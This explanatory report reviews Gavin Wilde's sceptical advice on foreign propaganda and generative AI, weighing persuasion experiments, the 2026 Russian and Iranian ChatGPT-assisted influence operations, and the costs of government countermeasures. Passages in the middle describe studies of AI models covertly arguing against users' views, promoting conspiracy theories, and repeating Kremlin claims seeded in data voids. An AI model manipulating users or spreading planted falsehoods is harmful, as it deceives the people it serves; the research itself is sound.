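# Gavin Wilde's recommendations for national-security policy on generative AI

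## Gavin Wilde and the debate his advice answers

Gavin Wilde is a former US national-security official who writes about Russia, propaganda, cyber operations and new technology. He worked on Russian election interference while in government, and since leaving he has argued that American leaders overestimate how much foreign propaganda affects people. His advice on generative AI builds on that argument. He grants that AI may bring far more synthetic material, but he doubts that watching for all of it will work and wants governments to focus on institutions instead.

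Only a small part of Wilde's writing deals with generative AI. Most of what an official could take from him on the subject comes from his broader work on online propaganda. The two need to be kept separate, because a claim about troll accounts in 2016 may not apply to software that generates text and speech.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe the underlying technology as deep-learning systems that use training data to produce such content. The term "deepfake" is narrower and means a synthetic recording, made with machine learning, that looks or sounds genuine. The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, writes about video and audio of people doing and saying things they never did.

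Wilde borrows Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook definition of propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do, for the propagandist's ends. Propaganda can therefore be accurate, and an attempt that fails completely still counts. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread on purpose. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or group to sway opinion or behaviour in a target population.

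In a case from October 2026, OpenAI disrupted covert Russian and Iranian operations that had used ChatGPT and invented journalists to plant propaganda in news outlets, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The company rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first time it had reported influence campaigns that it considered high-impact. Fluent text under a false byline is enough for this kind of operation, without a deepfake.

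### Career and writings

Wilde was an analyst at the US Department of Defense from 2009 to 2021, according to his curriculum vitae at the Latvian Institute of International Affairs. In 2018 and 2019 he was director for Russia, Baltic and Caucasus affairs at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. His job included coordinating work across the government against Russian influence campaigns, from counterintelligence to election security. In 2022 he joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and began teaching at Johns Hopkins University.

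His current position is less clear. The Carnegie Endowment's page *Gavin Wilde* now describes him as a former fellow, with no departure date, and as an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins and a nonresident fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities. Defense Priorities also lists him. LIIA lists him as a senior researcher, and RUSI, a British defence institute, lists him as a member of its State Threats Taskforce. But the Defense Priorities, LIIA and RUSI entries all still place him at Carnegie, so they are not good evidence of what he does now.

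Wilde did not start out as a sceptic, at least in print. In *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022), a short essay from his first year at Carnegie, he recalled working with analysts and national-security leaders to assess Kremlin-backed operations against US elections. He sensed then that complacency about the information age was harming the country. He wrote that national-security structures built for hard-power problems would have to evolve to examine the "cognitive and sociological" side of the threat. Two years later he was warning that national-security tools are poorly suited to the problem. The two positions can be reconciled, since closer study may show a threat to be smaller than it looked, but the change of tone is large and he does not explain it in either text.

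The later text is *From Panic to Policy* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review* and the fullest statement of his views. Two anonymous reviewers assessed it. Wilde argues from the history of communication research and from other people's studies, and ran no experiment of his own. The article discusses generative AI in only one sentence.

*Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), a research paper on deepfakes that Carnegie published that June, makes a case for institutional rather than digital remedies. Wilde discussed the paper in September on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In that interview, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025), he and the host, Justin Sherman, covered the long history of faked recordings, what deepfakes did or failed to do in the 2024 elections, and how policy might depend less on technology. This appears to be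 his latest public treatment of the subject. If so, all his advice predates the campaigns OpenAI described in October 2026.

Wilde is also listed as one of eleven contributors to the paper by Lai and colleagues, which came out of a Carnegie workshop on measuring the changes that generative AI causes. Four other people wrote the paper, so its conclusions are not necessarily his.

Two more of his pieces concern AI in war rather than synthetic media. In a 2023 essay for Just Security, *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, he worried that automated military decisions would make it harder for states to read one another's intentions. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, criticised armed forces for relying on a digital picture of the enemy that leaves out whatever sensors can't record. One of their examples is the American effort in the Vietnam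 War to find North Vietnamese supply lines by using computers to analyse data from sensors in the jungles of Laos. The system was expensive, at best mildly successful, and easy for people on the ground to fool.

In these pieces, as in his work on propaganda, Wilde doubts that human behaviour follows fixed laws that enough data would reveal. His doubt applies both to generals trying to predict an enemy and to propagandists trying to sway a crowd.

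### What Washington did after 2016

Wilde wrote *From Panic to Policy* in response to a particular period of American policy. Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, in part by spreading propaganda on social media. Few had expected either the interference or Donald Trump's victory, and analysts tried to work out how much the interference explained the result. According to Wilde, states fear information as a danger to their networks, a source of surprise for their intelligence services, and a threat to the public's sense of well-being. He thinks Russia succeeded on all three fronts in 2016, and that the effect on the public's sense of well-being was perhaps the most jarring.

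By 2020 the United States had used military, law-enforcement, diplomatic, intelligence, economic and public-messaging tools against the problem. In February 2018 prosecutors charged 13 suspects in a case against a Russian "troll farm", an outfit whose staff post under false identities. US Cyber Command, the military's arm for cyber operations, reportedly disrupted the troll farm's internet access around the midterm elections that November. Wilde cites the *Washington Post*, which reported that the operation took place on election day. In the autumn of 2020 the intelligence agencies warned Americans directly, and in advance, about Russian attempts to sway them. The Treasury added sanctions in April 2021.

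Part of this happened while Wilde was at the White House coordinating such efforts. He describes that work only in general terms and names no operation, so his role in any single measure is unknown. But he helped to run the policy he is criticising, which gives him some authority on how it looked from inside, though he could still be wrong about its effects.

Part of his complaint is that Washington built all this while researchers were still disputing whether the Russian campaign had changed how anyone voted. It also risked amplifying Russian operators at home and raising their standing in Moscow. He contrasts the situation with the Cold War, when Americans knew exactly what a nuclear weapon could do but were unsure of Soviet capabilities and intentions. With online propaganda, the hostile intent is plain and the methods are well documented, but the damage is unknown.

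Wilde accepts that states have good reason to be wary of foreign subversion, and he does not doubt that Russia and China attempt it. An obvious objection to his argument is that governments often act under uncertainty. Cutting off a troll farm for a day takes few resources, and an official might reasonably do it without waiting for political scientists to agree. Wilde's case therefore can't rest only on the argument that evidence should come before action, and also depends on his claim that the countermeasures themselves do harm.

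### A century of argument about media effects

Wilde sees a much older quarrel behind the one over 2016. The journalist Walter Lippmann had helped rally Americans behind the First World War, and in the 1920s and 1930s he and several contemporaries drew on that experience to explain how persuasion works. They assumed that media acted directly and powerfully on a public they considered unstable and easy to manipulate. Lippmann thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary citizens to master every important issue.

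Edward Bernays, a founder of the public-relations trade, took this as a licence. He called the technique "the engineering of consent" and held that government had a duty to interpret events for a public too dim or too bored to do it unaided. The communications theorist Harold Lasswell went further still and urged officials to protect democracy from authoritarianism by systematically manipulating their own citizens. (This is Wilde's reading of the three men, and an unfriendly one. He calls Lippmann's view misanthropic.)

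They shared a premise, now known as the direct-effects model, that a media message changes its audience's beliefs or behaviour uniformly and predictably. Later scholars nicknamed it the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" model. Wilde acknowledges that the nicknames are a caricature.

The philosopher John Dewey disagreed with Lippmann about where knowledge comes from. Lippmann traced it to individuals, each in isolated contact with the world, while Dewey thought it came from people dealing with one another. This matters for propaganda because whoever writes a message has great power over citizens who form their beliefs alone in front of it, but less over those who form them among friends, colleagues and rivals, where the message is one influence among many. The sociologist Joseph Klapper later gave the sceptical side its best-known finding, that media have little direct influence and mostly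 reinforce the attitudes people already hold.

The fear that the public was easily manipulated persisted despite these objections. In the 1950s, American leaders tried to teach citizens to tell healthy ideas from harmful communist ones. Wilde quotes the historian Jennifer Miller, who writes that these leaders treated democracy as a product of "psychological vigilance" more than of representative institutions or political rights. Meanwhile, television scholars gradually stopped looking for a uniform response to a given broadcast and began studying subtler processes: agenda-setting (which topics people come to think important), priming (which considerations they have in mind when they judge a politician) and framing (how the presentation of an issue affects their understanding of it).

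Media can still have effects, such as reinforcing a prejudice or keeping a scandal on the front page for a month. An official can therefore reject the hypodermic needle model entirely and still worry about foreign propaganda. Wilde allows that such propaganda can work, but he expects any effects to be indirect and mixed with other social and political conditions, so nobody can attribute a particular belief or vote to propaganda alone.

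The internet then revived the direct-effects model. Platforms could now record what people read, clicked and shared, and it seemed that anyone with enough of this data could work out what would persuade each person and show it to them. People came to associate this idea with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that harvested data from millions of Facebook users and sold it to political campaigns. Congress raised similar worries in 2023 about the Chinese-owned platform TikTok.

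Wilde criticizes this reasoning, which assumes that new technology will reveal previously unobservable facts about people, that automation will remove human bias, and that judgements will therefore be more accurate. He objects that people still have to decide what counts as data, and that large databases are bound to contain coincidental patterns that look like discoveries. No population is untouched by media, so researchers have no baseline against which to measure a burst of online activity. Even advertisers, who hold perhaps more personal data than anyone, rely on unsettled science when they assume that seeing an ad leads to clicking on it and clicking leads to buying. Wilde compares studying attitudes through social-media data to working out the plot of a film by staring into the projector's beam.

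Much of Wilde's advice depends on his next argument, that if researchers with all this data can't agree on how media change people, foreign adversaries probably understand it no better. This is plausible but not conclusive. A propagandist doesn't need a theory of persuasion to have an effect. One who tries a thousand messages and repeats the few that spread may get results that nobody can explain. Also, an effect that researchers can't isolate may be absent or may just be hard to see. Wilde's argument is therefore stronger against officials who are confident that propaganda works than against those who say they don't know and want to take precautions.

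### The 2024 sentence on AI

Wilde introduces generative AI near the end of *From Panic to Policy*, just after suggesting that more deliberate ignoring of online propaganda may be appropriate. He writes that AI now threatens to "open the floodgates" of synthetic content. In that situation, he argues, "hypervigilance is likely to be ineffective" and would take up a good deal of attention and lead to lost opportunities. The word seems to echo the "psychological vigilance" of the 1950s, though he doesn't draw the connection.

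He supports the sentence with two references, a January 2023 report by Josh Goldstein and colleagues on how language models might automate influence operations and a 2018 essay by Michael Caulfield on recalibrating the response to misinformation. Neither measures what AI-made propaganda does to an audience, so the sentence is best read as extending his general argument to a new case.

The likely reasoning is that fakes get cheaper to make every year while an official's working day stays the same length, so a policy of chasing each one works less well as the technology improves. Wilde doesn't say how much monitoring is too much. A small team that tracks the accounts behind a campaign, as OpenAI's investigators did in 2026, is quite different from an agency that tries to catch every false image. He also calls synthetic content in general "so-called deepfakes", although much of it is text. By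 2025 he used the word only for audiovisual material.

His 2024 sentence is about the volume of messages. He makes no claim there about whether a language model can write a more persuasive message than a paid troll, and many unconvincing messages would be a different problem from a few very persuasive ones.

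## How to judge whether AI-made propaganda is a threat

An official who shares Wilde's scepticism still has to tell a dangerous campaign from one that is merely active. A checklist can be drawn from *From Panic to Policy*, though Wilde doesn't provide one himself. Applying it to AI is an inference, because he was writing about online propaganda in general.

### The test

Wilde distinguishes between an adversary's intent, its activity, and the effect on the audience. A leaked plan is evidence of intent and a list of fake accounts is evidence of activity, but neither shows that anyone changed their mind.

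Wilde also warns against judging a campaign's impact by its volume. The number of posts or articles is easy to count, but it measures the propagandist's effort rather than the harm done. Generative AI makes the count even less useful, because a propagandist can now produce a thousand articles with almost no effort.

Any claim of impact also needs a baseline. In October 2026, for example, viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the analysis firm Graphika, reports no notable decline in activity. Wilde doubts that any baseline exists for attitudes, as opposed to bot counts.

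The threat also depends on domestic conditions. Wilde cites research suggesting that foreign interference succeeds mainly where people already doubt their institutions and leaders. He adds that American politicians and media figures have been among the biggest spreaders of falsehoods about election integrity. If a foreign account repeats a claim that a senator made last week, the claim is probably popular mostly because of the senator.

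Finally, Wilde wants officials to assume that even the best-resourced propagandists work under "identical, heavy constraints". He points to the US military, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed success and apparently little understanding of its audiences. This part of the test is the weakest because, unlike the other checks, it is an assumption about what adversaries know rather than a question an investigator can try to answer. Wilde's evidence for it also predates current AI.

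### The older evidence

Wilde relies most on a study of the 2016 election by Gregory Eady and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched the answers to posts from the accounts those users followed. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from a Russian troll farm, and the exposure was mostly among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Users saw far more posts from domestic news outlets and politicians than from the troll farm. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the troll farm's posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

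The study is good evidence against a large effect, especially since most of the exposed users had little reason to switch sides, but it can't rule out a tiny one. A sample of 1,500 gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points on a simple yes-or-no question, so the study could not have detected a shift of a tenth of a point. A shift that small could have mattered, because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided that election.

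The other studies Wilde cites come from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 election. The researchers changed what consenting users saw in their feeds. In one experiment, they replaced the algorithm's selection with a newest-first feed for three months. In another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, they cut posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. The experiments support Wilde only indirectly, because they did not involve foreign propaganda. They suggest that even a big change to someone's feed does little to their politics within a few months.

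Wilde acknowledges contrary findings. An earlier study found that the troll farm's Twitter activity predicted movements in the 2016 polls, and historical comparisons suggest that covertly spreading scandal about candidates, alongside threats, promises and donations, may affect election results. Eady's design seems better suited to the question than the poll study's, since tweets and polls can both move in response to the same news. But all this evidence concerns posts that people scrolled past, and it dates from a time when propagandists had to pay people to hold conversations for them.

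### What measuring AI's effect would take

Wilde had very little evidence to cite on AI itself when he wrote. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm generative AI might do to the information environment. Just over a third expressed fear for democratic decision-making. Only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off studies of questions such as whether people could tell AI content from human work.

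They argue that measuring AI's effect first requires a reliable way to detect AI-made content and a baseline from before it arrived. Researchers must also establish whether the affected system is fairly closed, like a court or hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy, and then account for everything else that influences it. Influence operations lack a good baseline because most of what is known about them comes from unsystematic case studies.

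Specific harms are easier to measure than a general loss of trust in democracy because researchers have something definite to count. To test whether AI sends voters to the wrong polling place, for example, they could ask people who meant to vote what information they used and whether it led them to the right building, then compare the answers with official records of voter suppression.

The evidence on deepfakes in the 2024 elections consists mostly of counts of how many were found. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of political AI content from elections that year and judged that half had no deceptive intent. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and other political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the major votes. The best-known American case had a domestic source, a political consultant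 who commissioned robocalls in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January primary.

This record is evidence against the forecasts of a flood, but it doesn't establish that the fakes had no effect. Wilde's rule against inferring harm from a high count also applies to inferring safety from a low one, particularly when the count leaves out every fake that nobody caught.

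### AI as a persuader

The newer experiments count much more heavily against Wilde's general view of persuasion. He concluded in 2024 that nobody could shape people's views with much skill or any reasonable expectation of success. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

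The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

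AI seems to persuade people more than human debaters do because it produces more argument. Its replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims.

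That last finding should worry anyone dealing with a propagandist. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a study of 3,996 Americans. Models that argued for a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it, just as models that argued against one lowered it. Later corrections reversed the increase. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, but a hostile state running its own model would leave that instruction out.

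But the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

Persuasion by chatbot also depends on whether people would sit through the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Most experiments ensure that people receive the message by paying them to take part. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements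 across two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But a campaign can pay to put an advertisement in front of viewers, while a long chat needs their cooperation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of two chatbots for eight weeks: an unmodified one, or one that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Some of the people with the unmodified chatbot then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21. (On the underlying attitude scale the gap is closer to tenfold, 0.034 standard deviations against 0.36.)

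They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. This fits Wilde's view fairly well, with some important limits. The stealth chatbot could argue only when its user raised the topic, so many people may have had little exposure to its arguments. A one-point effect could also matter if an adversary controlled a chatbot with tens of millions of users, and people do choose to discuss politics with AI. Still, the result suggests that a propagandist's main difficulty is now getting someone to sit through an argument rather than making a good one.

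### Effects other than persuasion

Wilde's test is mainly about beliefs and votes, but some campaigns may have other aims. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and passes them through paid influencers until ordinary users repeat them. The university's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* follows an early example, the false claim that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery, to news sites in Africa and then to social media.

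For their 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the Clemson researchers followed 11 such stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They explained their method in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Almost nobody had mentioned "Cartier" or "yacht" in connection with Zelenskyy before the relevant story appeared, so the researchers could count posts on X that contained both the story's word and his name, and watch their share rise from nearly zero. In the week after its launch, a story made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on average. The researchers also tracked the stories into Google searches.

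This avoids the baseline problem Wilde complains about, at least for one outcome. It also shows that a foreign campaign changed something measurable outside its own accounts. But the 11 stories were well documented, and including obscure failures might lower the average. Posts mocking the Cartier story also count the same as posts from people who believe it. Linvill grants that the campaign isn't necessarily trying to change minds, but he thinks changing the subject can be just as powerful, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

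Wilde accepts that media can set agendas, and he warns that adversaries gain when prominent observers declare an operation a success. But an official who asked only whether Storm-1516 had changed votes would miss what it seems designed to do. The test also needs to include public attention and the time officials spend issuing denials. The campaign is still running. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes an attempt that September to undermine trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves.

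Propaganda may also reach people through the chatbots they consult. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested topics, with 128 answers from each model. The researchers chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat such claims in general. It does suggest an easy way to put a claim in front of someone who has asked for information, without having to win an audience first.

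### Testing the October 2026 campaigns

The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 are a good test of Wilde's approach. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* assesses the impact of each operation separately from its methods, much as Wilde would want.

The intent is clear. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and that some of their work seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a front called the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The Iranian operators posed as seven different journalists.

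AI played a smaller part in the activity than the headlines implied. Much of the centre's published material was original research by its human staff. The Russians did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presented the case as proof that states can easily spread sophisticated propaganda "on a mass scale". The Iranians placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments in bulk, which were the most automated part of the campaign and seem to have attracted little attention.

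The evidence of effect is stronger in this case than in most, but it doesn't show that the propaganda changed anyone's opinion. In reports to their bosses, the operators boasted that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. They had reason to exaggerate, so OpenAI checked. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social-media accounts did. Some Russian claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

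This is a real change from two years earlier, when OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported no significant increase in audience due to the company's services and rated none of the five operations above 2 on a six-point scale. The new ones scored 4 and 5. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 to rank operations by how far their material spreads, so it doesn't measure whether that material makes readers in Buenos Aires think worse of Ukraine.

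Nobody seems to have a baseline for that. A fair comparison would also need a version of the campaign without ChatGPT, which might have looked rather similar because unwitting staff and gullible editors did so much of the work. In Michigan Public's (2024) coverage of earlier campaigns, Nimmo similarly said that AI can produce content but operators still struggle to get it in front of people in a credible way. Domestic conditions matter too, because the Iranian scheme depended on outlets that would publish a stranger without checking who he was.

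The superiors apparently learned about the campaign's success from the people they paid to run it, which gives some support to Wilde's assumption that propagandists are often guessing. The case justifies concern about planted stories in news media, but it gives much less reason to fear AI text itself.

### The case for more alarm

Many people in national security think this approach is too relaxed. Paul Nakasone, who led the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command until 2024, has argued that AI gives propaganda a new speed and scale. His main example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made internal GoLaxy documents public in August 2025. They say the documents describe a system that gathers social-media data, builds profiles of individuals, and writes tailored messages that lifelike fake personas deliver. GoLaxy had compiled data on at least 117 members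 of Congress. The company denied building such a network or profiling people.

On Wilde's test, the documents are evidence of intent and perhaps of capability, from a firm with a motive to impress its customers. They provide little evidence of results. The lower cost of producing propaganda is a more serious concern. Clemson researchers led by Morgan Wack examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site's operators doubled their output with AI while the articles stayed as persuasive as before. Greater output doesn't necessarily mean greater impact, but it gives propagandists more attempts. Together with the conversation experiments, this makes "identical, heavy constraints" look out of date, because propagandists can now easily write to each person individually,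 even though reaching people is still hard.

Experts are also worried about deepfakes. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, surveyed 54 specialists, who rated political video deepfakes 6.31 out of 7 as a threat. About 78% named election interference by deepfake video among the most urgent risks. These are perceptions, and only 11.9% of the 454 people contacted replied, so worried experts may have been more likely to respond. None of the respondents worked in Latin America, where the Russian centre operated. They also rated text as the least threatening medium overall, although the October campaigns relied mostly on text and the persuasion experiments used only text. Their ratings are a reason to investigate deepfakes, but weak evidence of how much harm deepfakes do.

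Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. This argument counts somewhat against the more dramatic predictions, but it would be stronger if people were looking hard for effects. Eady and colleagues used a design that could have detected a large effect, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI propaganda in real-world use. Private conversations leave no public trace, and Jackson notes that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

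So an official can be fairly confident that foreign AI propaganda isn't converting voters in large numbers, but should be much less confident that it isn't having small effects, swaying close elections or shaping next week's news. The Clemson method looks like the most practical way to learn more because it doesn't depend on detecting AI text. A researcher only has to track where a word like "Cartier" appears.

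## When a government should act against online content

Even if a foreign campaign has some effect, a government's attempt to stop it may do more harm than the campaign. Wilde thinks this is a serious risk when governments try to find, label, rebut, remove or outcompete particular messages. His arguments concern online propaganda in general, and he extends them to AI only in his 2024 remark about hypervigilance.

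### Officials as referees

Wilde doubts that government agencies can police public debate neutrally, because they answer to politicians. He thinks they are "destined to fall short". In his interview with Hendrix, *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (2024), he warned researchers and intelligence analysts that anyone who referees a political dispute becomes "a player on the field".

One of Wilde's examples, mentioned only briefly, is the Department of Homeland Security's effort to counter online disinformation, which privacy and free-speech advocates distrusted. He doesn't name the best-known part of that effort, the Disinformation Governance Board. The department announced the board in April 2022, suspended it about three weeks later and abolished it in August. Officials insisted that it would only coordinate work inside the department, but critics had already formed their opinions of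 it.

Wilde also notes that government contacts with social-media companies led to allegations of "soft censorship", and cites an essay on the case Missouri v. Biden. Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, alleging that federal officials had pressured companies into suppressing lawful posts about Covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty barred many kinds of contact between officials and the companies, but an appeals court undid most of his order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue over these contacts. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

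The facts are still in dispute. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* lists Judge Doughty's findings, including that the White House put "unrelenting pressure" on companies at least 22 times. In *murthy v. missouri*, Masnick (2026) accuses the judge of inventing quotations and taking others out of context. Masnick says one angry email that Doughty treated as proof of coercion was about a fault with Biden's Instagram account.

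The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. Under the terms described in Middle Tennessee State University's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may not threaten companies with punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech, and may not direct or veto moderation decisions. They may still give companies information to use as they wish, and say publicly that a post is wrong. The settlement is narrow. It lasts ten years, protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and leaves national-security powers intact, according to Particle News' *Federal Consent Decree Bars Three Agencies From Coercing Major Platforms*. In May 2026, the government settled Berenson v. Biden, another suit over pressure on platforms (Justice Department, 2026).

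Wilde's argument goes further than the settlement, since an agency can lose its reputation for neutrality without threatening anyone. The history of the case supports him, because one administration defended work as protecting the public and the next regarded the same work as censorship. However, a government doesn't become neutral just by giving up refereeing. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that in July 2026 a judge temporarily blocked a State Department policy that was meant to fight censorship. The judge found that a research coalition would probably be able to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation.

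### What alarm does to trust

Wilde also argues that intervention can erode the trust it is meant to protect. If leaders keep telling citizens that foreigners are manipulating their neighbours, citizens may start to doubt elections and accept tighter limits on speech.

His main evidence is an experiment that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) reported in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*. In May 2022 they randomly divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarmist article about disinformation, another read an article that cited the same studies but added evidence that disinformation has limited reach, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

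The control group already rated the threat at 5.6. The alarmist article raised the rating by 0.17 points, while the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarmist article also increased support for restrictive regulation of online speech by 0.19 points and reduced satisfaction with American democracy by the same amount, while the balanced article did neither. Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system.

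These effects are small. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that the result for satisfaction was barely significant. The result for regulation was about as close to the threshold for significance (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.38). They expect repeated warnings to have a larger cumulative effect, but they tested only one article. They also exclude Taiwan, Ukraine and countries with weak media institutions from their argument.

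Later studies had mixed results on whether messages about online misinformation lower satisfaction with democracy. In an experiment around the 2022 midterms, Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and R. Kelly Garrett found that they did, even when the messages described misinformation as relatively rare, according to Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*. For *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues surveyed about 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, no message affected satisfaction, but alarmist messages increased polarisation and balanced ones made people more willing to argue back.

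Alarming messages about disinformation seem to make people more worried, but their effect on people's view of democracy is uncertain. The American result from 2022 suggests that merely raising the subject can do damage, even in a calm tone. All three experiments used messages about disinformation in general, so a short notice about a particular fake account might have quite different effects.

### Success that adversaries did not earn

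Covert operations can succeed partly because prominent observers declare them successful, an idea Wilde takes from the intelligence scholar Rory Cormac and colleagues. Olga Belogolova, who investigated Russian operations at Facebook, gave Hendrix an example. Just before the 2018 midterms, the Russian troll farm launched a website with a message that Americans were powerless to stop the interference. The site's address made its origin obvious, apparently because the operators wanted investigators to find it and spread its claim.

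In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* (2024), Wilde, Belogolova, Lee Foster and Thomas Rid want officials to ask three questions before exposing a disinformation operation. They should ask whether they can support their claims with hard evidence they are willing to share, whether exposure will revive a dying story, and whether it will damage trust in public institutions and the media.

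Wilde and his co-authors note that a Russian front called the Strategic Culture Foundation kept publishing after Washington exposed and sanctioned it, and infer that Russian intelligence probably designs campaigns to benefit from exposure. But the front may have kept publishing just because it was cheap to run. Their argument is stronger against hype than against disclosure. Belogolova said that Meta tried to make its regular reports on influence operations boring, and sometimes mocked the operators for reaching so few people. Officials could disclose operations in the same way.

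### Copying what democracies condemn

The US military's Central Command reportedly created a small network of fake social-media profiles to boost its messages. Wilde notes that outsiders easily detected the network and that it closely resembled the Russian conduct that outraged Washington in 2016. He worries that when America condemns foreign propaganda, such operations make it look hypocritical to the partners it needs. This is a strong argument against covert counter-propaganda, but it doesn't apply to an agency that openly publishes evidence about someone else's fake accounts.

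The proposed ban on TikTok is a less clear example. Wilde quotes a commentator who called a ban "un-American" and the risk unproven. He told Hendrix that people could debate the law's merits, but that the discussion had treated Americans as empty vessels that anyone with an account could fill. Brooking and Shapiro (2021), in *The Bigger Threat Was Always Domestic*, similarly warned that describing disinformation as a national-security problem invites blunt responses, such as speech regulations and government firewalls.

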